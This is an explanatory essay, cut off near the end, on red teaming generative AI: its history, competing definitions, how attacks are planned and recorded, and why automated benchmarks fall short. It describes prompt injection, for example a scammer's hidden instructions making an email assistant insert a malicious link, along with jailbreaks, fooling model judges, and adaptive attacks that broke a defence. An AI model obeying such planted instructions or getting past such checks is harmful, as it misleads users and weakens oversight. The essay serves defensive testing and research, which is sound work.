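# Red teaming as a security discipline for generative AI: the case for it, the evidence and the limits

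## What red teaming is and how it came to generative AI

Red teaming is an organised effort to find a system's faults by acting as an attacker or a difficult user. Armies used it first, to test their plans, and computer security specialists later used it to test networks. Developers of generative AI now use it on their own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a central practice for assessing whether such products are safe and secure. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which has a stake in that judgement, but US policymakers had reached much the same view by 2023. There is less agreement on what the term covers, and two organisations that both report "red teaming" a product may have done quite different things.

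### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Prussian army. In the early 19th century its officers took up Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for the Prussian side and red pieces for the enemy, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. The American usage dates from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran military simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. According to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), which draws on the World Economic Forum, the US military helped popularise the method by setting "enemy" teams against its own strategies and defences.

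Red teaming moved into computing in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses that needed fixing. In the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". In June 1997 the NSA acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver, an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. After the attacks of September 2001, testers also tested building locks and whether staff could be tricked, as well as networks.

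The term also took on another meaning in the same period, when the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers and officials to question assumptions and argue the contrary case during planning. This does not require anyone to imitate an enemy's attack. Majumdar and colleagues regard such critical thinking as the original purpose of red teaming, and they object that AI developers have reduced red teaming to looking for flaws in finished models. The history they give only partly supports them, since someone played the enemy in both Kriegsspiel and the RAND simulations.

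### The move to AI

Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities and tried "evasion" attacks on older machine-learning models, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI had heard of red teaming except people with a military or cybersecurity background.

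Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023. Products of this kind connected language models to databases, tools and outside sources, which gave Microsoft's red team more products to test and more kinds of fault to look for. By October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. In August 2023 thousands of people at DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, tried to get chatbots to produce things they should withhold, such as credit card information. The White House and several technology companies backed the event.

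On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied heavily on red teaming. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write guidelines for such tests and required developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. The next day Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* said policymakers and industry leaders were rallying around red teaming as the "go-to practice" for finding flaws in AI. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society complained in the article that red teaming was already pushing aside other ways of holding developers to account.

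### Models, systems and two kinds of attack

A generative model produces text, images, audio or code in response to an input. Users seldom use the model alone. They use an AI system, which is the whole product around the model, including its filters, data sources, tools and permissions. The difference matters to testers because much of the risk comes from how the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records. An error in a patient record can do more damage than one in a short story.

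An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, files or a browser. The glossary in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines agents as software that takes self-directed actions towards a goal set from outside. An attacker who defeats an agent may get an email sent or a file deleted, while defeating a chatbot usually produces bad text.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection makes a model depart from its assigned task by giving it instructions, which the attacker often hides in material the model reads. Security researchers call this agent hijacking when the target is an agent. NIST attributes the weakness to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The model receives both as text and may not distinguish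 between them.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but a hidden prompt injection often harms the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing concealed instructions, the assistant follows them and adds a malicious link to its output, and the user may click on it.

### How red teaming differs from other tests

Suppose a bank is about to give its customers a chatbot that can look up accounts and read documents they upload. The bank could test it in several ways.

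- It could order a penetration test. By NIST's *penetration testing* definition, assessors who typically work under specific constraints try to defeat the security features of an information system. Here they might have two weeks and a list of permitted servers, and try to get past the login page to the customer database.
- It could run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Engineers send the chatbot 1,000 prepared harmful requests and count the refusals. They can repeat the run next month or on a rival model and compare the scores. Nobody rewrites a request in the light of the last answer.
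- It could open a bug bounty, publishing rules and paying any outsider who reports a valid fault. The bank gets many testers this way but has little say over where they look.
- It could commission a red team. The team picks an outcome that would hurt the bank, such as one customer obtaining another's statement, and tries whatever might lead there: a persuasive conversation, a doctored upload, a careless permission in the account lookup. When one approach fails, the team changes it.

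The boundaries are loose in practice. A red team may use a penetration tester's methods, and its findings can supply items for the next benchmark. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the 2023 order's attention to testing but warned against conflating these activities. It argued that red teaming should not replace penetration tests, bug bounties or automated scanning, and that testing of any kind is only one part of a security programme.

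### The competing definitions

NIST's online glossary defines *red team* in the older, security sense, as a group authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an enterprise. Imitating an adversary is essential to this definition. The group aims to improve the enterprise's security by showing, in an operational environment, what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders.

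*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming much more broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said that this testing "often" takes place under controlled conditions with the developers involved, and that it is "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. Because of the qualifiers "often" and "most often", a test could count as red-teaming with no adversary, no dedicated team and no bearing on security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that the order had made the term cover potentially many kinds of test.

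President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but NIST still uses part of its definition of red teaming. The NIST guide *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) had already copied the definition's opening sentence, and NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still repeats that sentence and cites the guide. Both omit the sentence about adversarial methods, so their version is looser than the original and doesn't mention an attacker. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy has a fuller version that restores "often adopting adversarial methods" and mentions undesirable behaviour and misuse, but leaves out harmful or discriminatory outputs.

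*AI Red Teaming*, from another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats the practice as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and as a subset of the testing that software engineers have done for decades. Taken literally, that definition would exclude Microsoft's team, which tests its own company's products. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found that significant questions remain about what the term means and how it relates to the practice in cybersecurity. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, raises the possibility that "red teaming" is not the right term for AI.

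### What the wider meaning adds

The wider meaning of red teaming also covers harmful output, ordinary users and faults unrelated to security. Most developers would call it a failure if a chatbot produced hate speech, even if no intruder got in and no data leaked. Microsoft's team therefore imitates people with no hostile intent as well as attackers. It has held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a user in distress, to see how the system responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident than when someone works to obtain it.

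Red teaming for bias can involve hardly anything that resembles an attack. In one operation, the team wrote prompts for an image generator that described people in common scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating their genders. The team sent each prompt 50 times and manually labelled the genders of the people in the images.

Results are harder to interpret when red teams test generative AI for harmful answers as well as security flaws. A traditional security vulnerability is usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate for severity. A harmful answer may appear on one attempt and not the next, testers often cannot tell why a particular prompt produced it, and people can disagree about whether it is harmful. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society told Axios in 2023 that companies and policymakers had not yet decided what the models should be allowed to share, which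 complicates the search for violations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that it was unclear whether US protections for good-faith security research extend to people who probe a model for bias.

The complaint that AI has stretched the term and Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that AI has narrowed it can both be right. Red teams now look for more kinds of fault, but they often test a single model rather than an organisation, including its plans and people.

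### The claim to be tested

A strong version of the case for red teaming holds that it should be the main method for testing generative models, with repeated rounds in which testers attack and developers repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues supply much of the argument but do not go quite so far, since they treat benchmarks as a useful complement and also give regulation a role. The strong claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

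Automated tests are not enough on their own. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody has already described, but a model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody has described, and no single set of benchmarks suits every use. Automation can still help with the attacks. Microsoft's red team uses its own open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score the responses in bulk, while people decide which risks matter and judge the difficult cases.

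Even if benchmarks are inadequate, a red team might find little that they miss, or only oddities that no real attacker or customer would encounter. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite their own operations as examples of discovery, including one that explored whether a persuasive model could run scams by voice. These cases show that a red team can find serious faults, but showing that it finds more than an automated test requires trying both on the same system.

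Repeated rounds of testing and repair, which practitioners call the break-fix cycle, are meant to make systems safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues want an attack to cost more than the attacker could gain from it, but they do not expect any system to become foolproof, and they acknowledge that a repair can introduce new risks. The outcome also depends on people outside the red team. At Microsoft, the testers only identify risks, and product teams develop the repairs. Majumdar and colleagues call the exercise merely performative if no one tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

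The word "main" also implies a comparison. Even if red teaming finds faults and leads to repairs, it has to compete for staff and money with safer design, monitoring after release and other kinds of testing. Majumdar and colleagues want more and broader red teaming, but they still regard it as only a small part of the tools a developer needs.

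## How an attack is planned and described

Before a red team attacks a system, it chooses the harm it is looking for, obtains permission and agrees on what will count as a failure. It records each attack so that someone else can repeat it. These steps help the team answer colleagues who ask how to reproduce a fault, how much damage it could do and who should repair it. Someone who spends an afternoon typing odd requests into a chatbot may also find a real fault, but will have difficulty answering those questions without this preparation.

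Running the attacks can take less than half the time spent on a red teaming exercise. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's online safety regulator, includes a fictional exercise in which 12 people test a chatbot for eating disorder content. Ofcom estimates the work at 143 person-days, with 55 for running the attacks and the rest for planning, analysis and reporting. The estimate excludes repairs.

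### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the Microsoft red team's operations to develop a standard five-part form for describing an attack.

- The system is the whole model or application under test.
- The actor is the person, or group of people, whom the team imitates.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures cover what the actor does. A tactic is a broad stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method, such as a jailbreak. The procedure is the set of steps that someone would need to reproduce the attack.
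- The weakness is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that results, such as hateful output or an intruder gaining extra permissions.

Their example of the email assistant and the scammer shows how the parts fit together. The system is the assistant, the mailbox it reads and the screen that shows its summaries. The actor is the scammer, who needs no account on the system and can reach it by sending the user a message. The technique is a hidden prompt injection. The scammer's tactical aim is to show the user a link through a tool the user trusts. A red team's internal record would give the full procedure, including the exact message, but a public account can omit it and still make sense. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link. A user who clicks it might lose data or get malware on their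 computer.

Recording the weakness and the impact separately is useful. If the team reported only that a user could be led to malicious software, the company might block that one link and do nothing more. Another scammer could then exploit the same weakness to make the assistant misreport an invoice.

### The two public catalogues

Microsoft's team labels tactics and techniques, where possible, with entries from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks and devices generally, and MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

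ATT&CK grew out of exercises in which MITRE's researchers imitated attackers inside a heavily monitored part of their own corporate network. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the attacking team used it to write scenarios and the defending team used it to measure how much they detected. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics in the part on company networks and cloud services alone, and some of the newest entries concern AI.

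MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, an intruder's tactic may be to get passwords, and the technique may be to copy the ones an operating system has stored. In MITRE's ATT&CK, a "procedure" is something investigators have seen a real attacker do, whereas in Microsoft's scheme it is whatever the testers did. Most of the evidence for ATT&CK procedures comes from public incident reports. An ATT&CK label on a finding is therefore not evidence that criminals have used the same attack on an AI product.

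MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens up, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, highlights two tactics that ATT&CK lacks: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by practising on a substitute model. Some ATLAS entries are based only on laboratory work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a new field that grades the evidence for each technique, in which "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A security leader may reasonably give such a technique less weight than one that attackers already use.

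With shared labels, analysts can compare incidents. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. Defenders who block one may stop several attacks at once.

The labels change, however. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that ATT&CK's tactic "Defense Evasion" became two tactics, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Microsoft's published cases use the old name, which is no longer in ATT&CK for company networks. A report of an attack should therefore name the catalogue and the version.

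### Actors with no bad intent

Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that their scheme does not assume adversarial intent, unlike MITRE's catalogues, which describe adversaries. The actor may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, as in the team's tests with a user in distress and with everyday prompts for an image generator. Ofcom likewise lists ordinary use as a scenario to test, along with deliberate misuse and attempts to get past safety filters. Its example is someone who asks a chatbot for health tips and receives false medical information.

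The choice of actor affects how seriously a company should take a finding. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a fault that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users seldom have exchanges that long. That argument is reasonable if the actor is a casual user asking about recipes, but weak if the actor is a determined fraudster or a lonely person who talks to the chatbot every night.

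### Planning backwards from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start with impact, although it comes last in Microsoft's scheme, because they think this is more likely to produce findings tied to real-world risks than starting from attack strategies. The team first considers what the system can do and where people will use it, and decides which harms would matter. It then works back to how someone could cause them.

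Suppose the owner of the email assistant most fears the theft of private emails. Working back from that harm, the team asks how an attacker could get text out of the mailbox. If the assistant can only display summaries, an attacker needs the user to click on something. If it can also send messages, the attacker may not need the user to do anything, and the team should spend more time on that permission. A team that began with prompt injection might show only that the assistant follows planted instructions, without learning whether this would harm anyone.

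Ofcom's fictional exercise follows the same order. The team agrees on a definition of eating disorder content and collects examples that do and don't meet it. It reviews past incidents on the service and asks the model's developer about known vulnerabilities. Then it invents actors, including a child who comes across such content while asking about food or exercise, and a child who already has an eating disorder and searches for it. The team writes prompts only after these steps. OWASP's *AI security testing* also has testers identify likely threats before they design attack scenarios.

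Planning of this kind can miss a harm that nobody thought of. Ofcom also describes open-ended exercises, in which testers search a system for any kind of harmful content. A team with enough time would benefit from running both kinds of exercise.

### The course of an exercise

Ofcom divides an exercise into four steps: planning it, running it, analysing the results and acting on them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that works on software security, released a guide to red teaming generative AI. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out eight phases for testing models, applications and agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July from the public comment draft, so the final version may differ in detail.

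| Ofcom's step | OWASP's phase | What the team does, in NeuralTrust's account of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning | Defines objectives, assembles the right skills and sets rules of engagement |
| Planning | Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target's design, behaviour and defences |
| Planning | Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and turns the chart into a test plan |
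| Running | Exploitation | Carries out the attacks, grouped by the kind of harm they target |
| Running | Persistence | Checks whether a compromise outlasts one session and whether it opens the way to restricted actions |
| Analysing | Impact assessment | Works out which data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is |
| Analysing | Reporting | Scores the results and explains them to executives, engineers and compliance staff |
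| Acting | Remediation | Turns successful attacks into detection rules and repeatable tests |

The match is rough because Ofcom wrote mainly about harmful content, and its paper has no real counterpart to the persistence phase, which matters most for agents that keep a memory between sessions.

A written scope states which functions, users and harms the team will test. Permission can be harder to establish. Ofcom notes that some model developers prohibit outsiders from red teaming their systems, and that people who do so anyway risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. A company that builds on another firm's model should therefore check that firm's terms as well as its own rules. An employer's approval also cannot make an unlawful test lawful. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is an offence under UK law, so a company cannot test directly whether its model produces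 any.

The plan also has to specify what access the testers have. They might use the same interface as customers, a programming interface, or a copy of the model. CyberDefenders calls access the central variable in attacks on machine learning, because more access makes more techniques possible. An attack that requires a copy of the model is weak evidence of what a scammer with only an email address could do.

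Before the attacks begin, the team needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Ofcom recommends a clear definition of the harm, with examples, and a threshold above which the model counts as unsafe. In the email case, the team could record a failure when the scammer's link appears in the summary, when a test user clicks on it, or when data leave the mailbox, and each choice would give a different failure rate for the same attempts. The rule should also state how many attempts the attacker gets, since the assistant may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt but not on the next.

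Some testers prefer a scale to a pass or fail. ActiveFence, a company that tests models, has used a five-grade scale that separates refusals from answers in which the model failed to recognise the request or produced nonsense. Neither kind of answer does harm now, but ActiveFence argues that the distinction matters because a model that did not understand a dangerous request may comply with it once it becomes more capable.

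Good records let someone other than the original tester check a finding. At a minimum, they should cover the version of the system, the access used, the inputs, the number of attempts and the responses. Ofcom wants firms to document their methods and share results as widely as possible, although developers often choose not to disclose their findings. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists a report of the results and a separate final report among the documents to be produced.

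After the red team reports its findings, a firm can retrain the model, add filters, limit who may use the product or cancel its release. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to launch. Firms that do make repairs still need to test again, and Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change. Japan AISI's main guide provides for red teaming both before and after release.

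In the draft OWASP manual, successful attacks become regression tests, which developers run automatically on later versions to see whether an old fault has returned. Such a test takes little effort and is worth having, but it only replays a known attack. If the email assistant passes, the company knows only that one hidden message no longer works. Testers have to try new messages to learn whether the weakness is gone.

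### What the structure gains and what it can miss

The main benefit is repeatable findings. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and that users can choose which model to run them on. A company could then run the same exercise on two products, or on one product before and after a repair.

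A structured description also makes it easier to decide who should fix what. At Microsoft, product teams develop the fixes, so a finding has to make sense to people who were not at the test. In the email case, the team that built the application can change how it displays links, but only the model's developer can train the model to separate instructions from data more reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need more than one fix. Their scheme has no field for an owner or a deadline, so a company that wants either has to add it.

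Testers who use a catalogue may look only for what it lists. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS because it has seen teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But a catalogue can easily become a checkbox exercise too. Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that nobody should expect to cover all of it, partly because attackers can carry out a single technique in many ways. Yet Virkud, Inam and colleagues write in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that organisations increasingly judge their security by ATT&CK "coverage", and that it is unclear whether coverage is a suitable measure.

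The problem is worse for AI because the list is growing quickly. ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 and about 170 by May 2026. A team that had worked through every entry in September would have had nearly 60 more to consider by May, and it would still not have tested for the distressed user or the biased image generator.

Strom and colleagues reserve the term "red teaming" for adversarial work that does not rely on known threat intelligence, and call the imitation of known attackers "adversary emulation". By that standard, a team that only replays catalogue entries is not red teaming. Microsoft's team starts its planning from the harm and adds MITRE's labels "whenever possible", so it can still record an attack that matches no entry.

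## The theoretical case: why automated tests alone fall short

Benchmarks and catalogues of known attacks both leave out any attack that nobody has listed. Critics of automated testing have several other arguments, but an "automated test" can be either a fixed set of inputs or a program that invents new attacks as it runs, and most of the arguments are much stronger against the fixed set.

### Too many inputs and no agreed measure of coverage

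Even simple machines can have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

A chatbot accepts any text up to its length limit, and small changes of wording can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on testing agents for prompt injection, cites a case in which rewriting one data-leak attack raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. A tester who had tried only the original version would have found no problem.

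Software engineers manage large input spaces by measuring coverage, such as statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes such measures as approximating how much of a program's behaviour the tests have exercised, whether or not the outputs were correct. An engineer whose tests have run 60% of the code can see which 40% is still untested. A language model performs largely the same arithmetic on every input, so statement coverage reveals little about how much of its behaviour has been tested.

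Researchers have instead tried counting how many of a model's neurons, the small units inside it, the tests cover. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered once some test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these measures on language models older and smaller than today's leading ones. Coverage usually rose as the tests became more varied, but inputs designed to make the model err added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs containing noise. Coverage is therefore some guide to how varied the tests are, but very little guide to whether they would expose faults.

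Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose counting only the internal signals that relate to safety. They identify those signals with a small set of harmful prompts, then score a test suite by how widely it activates them. In their experiments, the score rose with good jailbreak tests but not with duplicates or harmless inputs. This is an improvement, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the signals come from harms that someone thought to include in the prompts.

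Other researchers count categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories its attacks reached. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) counts successes across categories of a safety policy, and notes that a higher score can mean either a better testing method or a less safe model. Likewise, if a company's score falls after a repair, the model may be safer or the testing may have got worse.

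In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough, and say that practitioners rely on judgements specific to each project.

### The test oracle problem

Even with enough inputs, someone or something has to decide whether each output is right. Software engineers call a procedure that does this a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the example of a program that squares its input. Given 7, it should return 49, and a computer can check a million such answers without help. Many real programs have no specification that precise. Testers may then compare the output with an older version's, but when no other way of checking is adequate, a person has to decide.

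Generative models make the problem worse. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to a picture produces the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Ordinary quality is also hard to specify, because an agent can answer one request in many acceptable ways.

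Developers often use another language model as the judge, which decides whether an attack attempt succeeded. Rando and colleagues object that this is circular, and they also list practical faults. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence whose filter resembles the judge may get a near-perfect score because both miss the same answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as detecting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has used human specialists.

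*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models to decide whether software behaves correctly. In just over half of that work, the model reached a verdict without any specification of correct behavior. The paper suggests asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. That is also a good question for a vendor who reports that a chatbot passed 98% of its safety tests.

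The oracle problem is more serious for some faults than for others. Testers can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send an email by looking in the outbox. Rando and colleagues accept that the success of such attacks can often be measured directly. This argument against relying on automated tests alone is therefore strongest for harmful content and much weaker for unauthorised actions.

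Human judges don't fully solve this problem either. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats all oracles as useful but fallible aids, and gives this as one reason skilled testing isn't routine work, even for ordinary software.

### Outputs that vary between runs

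A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can turn this randomness off, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying results even then. According to Willison's (2025) summary, this happens because the load on the server changes how many requests the system processes together, which alters the calculation. Thinking Machines released code to address the cause, so some of the variation is an engineering choice.

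Variation in an agent's output makes a single pass or fail hard to interpret. Huo and colleagues note that when an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample or a problem in the environment. One bad step early in a long task can also spoil the rest of it.

However, this is a weak argument against automation, because the test can be run many times, and programs do that better than people. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same point as a reason to automate, since testing at scale helps them estimate how likely a failure is. Repetition also has limits, because a series of runs without a failure puts only an upper bound on the failure rate.

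### Harm that depends on the setting

A developer cannot know every use that customers will find for its model. Huo and colleagues describe a bank that uses an agent to approve loans. A mistake could break lending rules or disrupt the bank's other processes, and a general chatbot benchmark is unlikely to test for either. Wei and colleagues add that safety requirements vary over time and between uses, so success on one fixed dataset does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

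Which attacks are worth testing also depends on the model's abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a large model may follow malicious instructions written in an encoding that a smaller model cannot read. Testing the smaller model for that attack would probably waste time.

This is a good argument against relying on somebody else's benchmark, but a much weaker one against automation, because the bank can write its own tests. Once its staff have decided that no customer should receive another customer's statement, a program can check for that every night, though deciding what to check is harder to automate.

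Some researchers reply that context doesn't matter for the worst outputs. They argue that a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whoever asks, and that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than getting a classifier to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that such knowledge can take many forms and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. It is hard to write a rule that catches every case.

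### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes approach to suit the particular system or defence, while a benchmark presents the same items however the system responds. Developers can also train or filter against those items, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the system will handle the next attack. According to *AutoPI*, fixed benchmarks saturate quickly (scores approach the limit and stop distinguishing between systems), and defences that succeed on one benchmark often fail on another.

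The paper's example is SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. Its developers trained a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger types it had not seen. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. Testing on attacks held back from training is good practice, but those attacks were not designed to defeat that particular defence.

Rando and colleagues distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. Newer models may well resist most attacks better than older ones, yet most can still produce harmful output under attack. A benchmark score is an average over its items, but an attacker needs only one input that works. This is the strongest argument against fixed tests, although only experiments can show how far a given system's worst case falls below its average.

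### What remains unknown after a harmful output

Suppose a red team finds that the bank's chatbot tells a customer in debt to stop opening letters from creditors. Bullwinkel and colleagues identify three things the team may still not know.

- How likely is the answer to recur? Engineers can send the same message 500 times and count the failures. They cannot do that for every similar message, because nobody can say where "similar" ends.
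- Why did it happen? Nobody can point to a faulty line in the model, as a programmer often can in ordinary code. The team therefore has little idea which other messages would produce the same advice.
- Does it count as harm? A debt adviser might call the answer dangerous, while a product manager might call it merely unhelpful. The bank needs a detailed policy to settle the matter, and may not have one.

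An ordinary software flaw usually leaves fewer open questions. Microsoft's team found that an AI application for processing videos used an outdated component, which could let an attacker reach internal resources with a malicious file. The weakness was a well-known type with an identifiable cause. The service installed a secure version of the component and isolated it from the network. *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), a TechTarget Japan article based on a talk by Salesforce security specialist Jason Ross, reports that testers could also tell clearly whether an attack had succeeded in older security tests.

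Repeated runs can give a better estimate of how likely a failure is, and a good policy can settle many disputes about harm. Not knowing why a failure occurred is a bigger problem for developers who rely on repeated repair, because they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the cause.

### A theoretical limit on alignment

Alignment here means adjusting a model to show more of the behaviour its developers want and less of what they don't. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, alignment cannot protect a model against every possible prompt.

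They treat the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P, the probability the model gives to any piece of text, is a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt is α, which alignment makes small. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem states that if α is above zero, however small, there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is about as bad as that of its ill-behaved component. This is possible because the weights of the two components change with the text the model has received.

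The proof also gives a length, in sentences, at which such a prompt is guaranteed to exist:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how distinct the two components are, and ε is how close the score must come to the ill-behaved component's level. Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, large improvements in alignment add only modest protection. Reducing α from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the term that contains it. Shorter prompts may also work, since the formula gives an upper bound.

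The result depends on several assumptions. The ill-behaved component must stay bad whatever text comes before it and remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one as the text grows. The model must stay fixed after training, so that users can influence it only through prompts. Each sentence must have a true score, which sets aside the oracle problem. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more complicated in reality. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, not a long answer.

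Their experiments on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, gave results consistent with the theory. But they could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used specially trained substitutes. The mixture is therefore a plausible description, but the experiments don't show that it holds for every model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the paper to support the claim that a sufficiently long prompt can elicit any output a model has a non-zero probability of producing. That claim is broader than the theorem, which concerns only average behaviour under the mixture assumptions.

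The result is a good reason not to treat alignment training as a guarantee in a real product. Within the theory, putting safety instructions before the user's text or generating several answers and selecting the best increases the prompt length that the proof requires, without removing the problem. But the theorem does not show that an attacker could find the prompt at a reasonable cost, or get it past separate filters and monitoring. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might help in theory. The result is compatible with Microsoft's aim of making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

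The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one way of testing over another. Red teams and benchmarks both have to find the bad prompt, and neither can show that none exists. Later theory has addressed other questions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, works out the best any alignment method could achieve with a given starting model and measure of good behaviour.

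### Objections from ordinary software

Nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either, yet automated testing finds many of its faults. In fuzzing, for example, a program feeds random inputs to a system and checks for crashes and similar failures. Barr and colleagues explain that this works because some expectations hold for nearly all inputs. A crash is almost always a fault, so a fuzzer can find faults without a description of the correct output.

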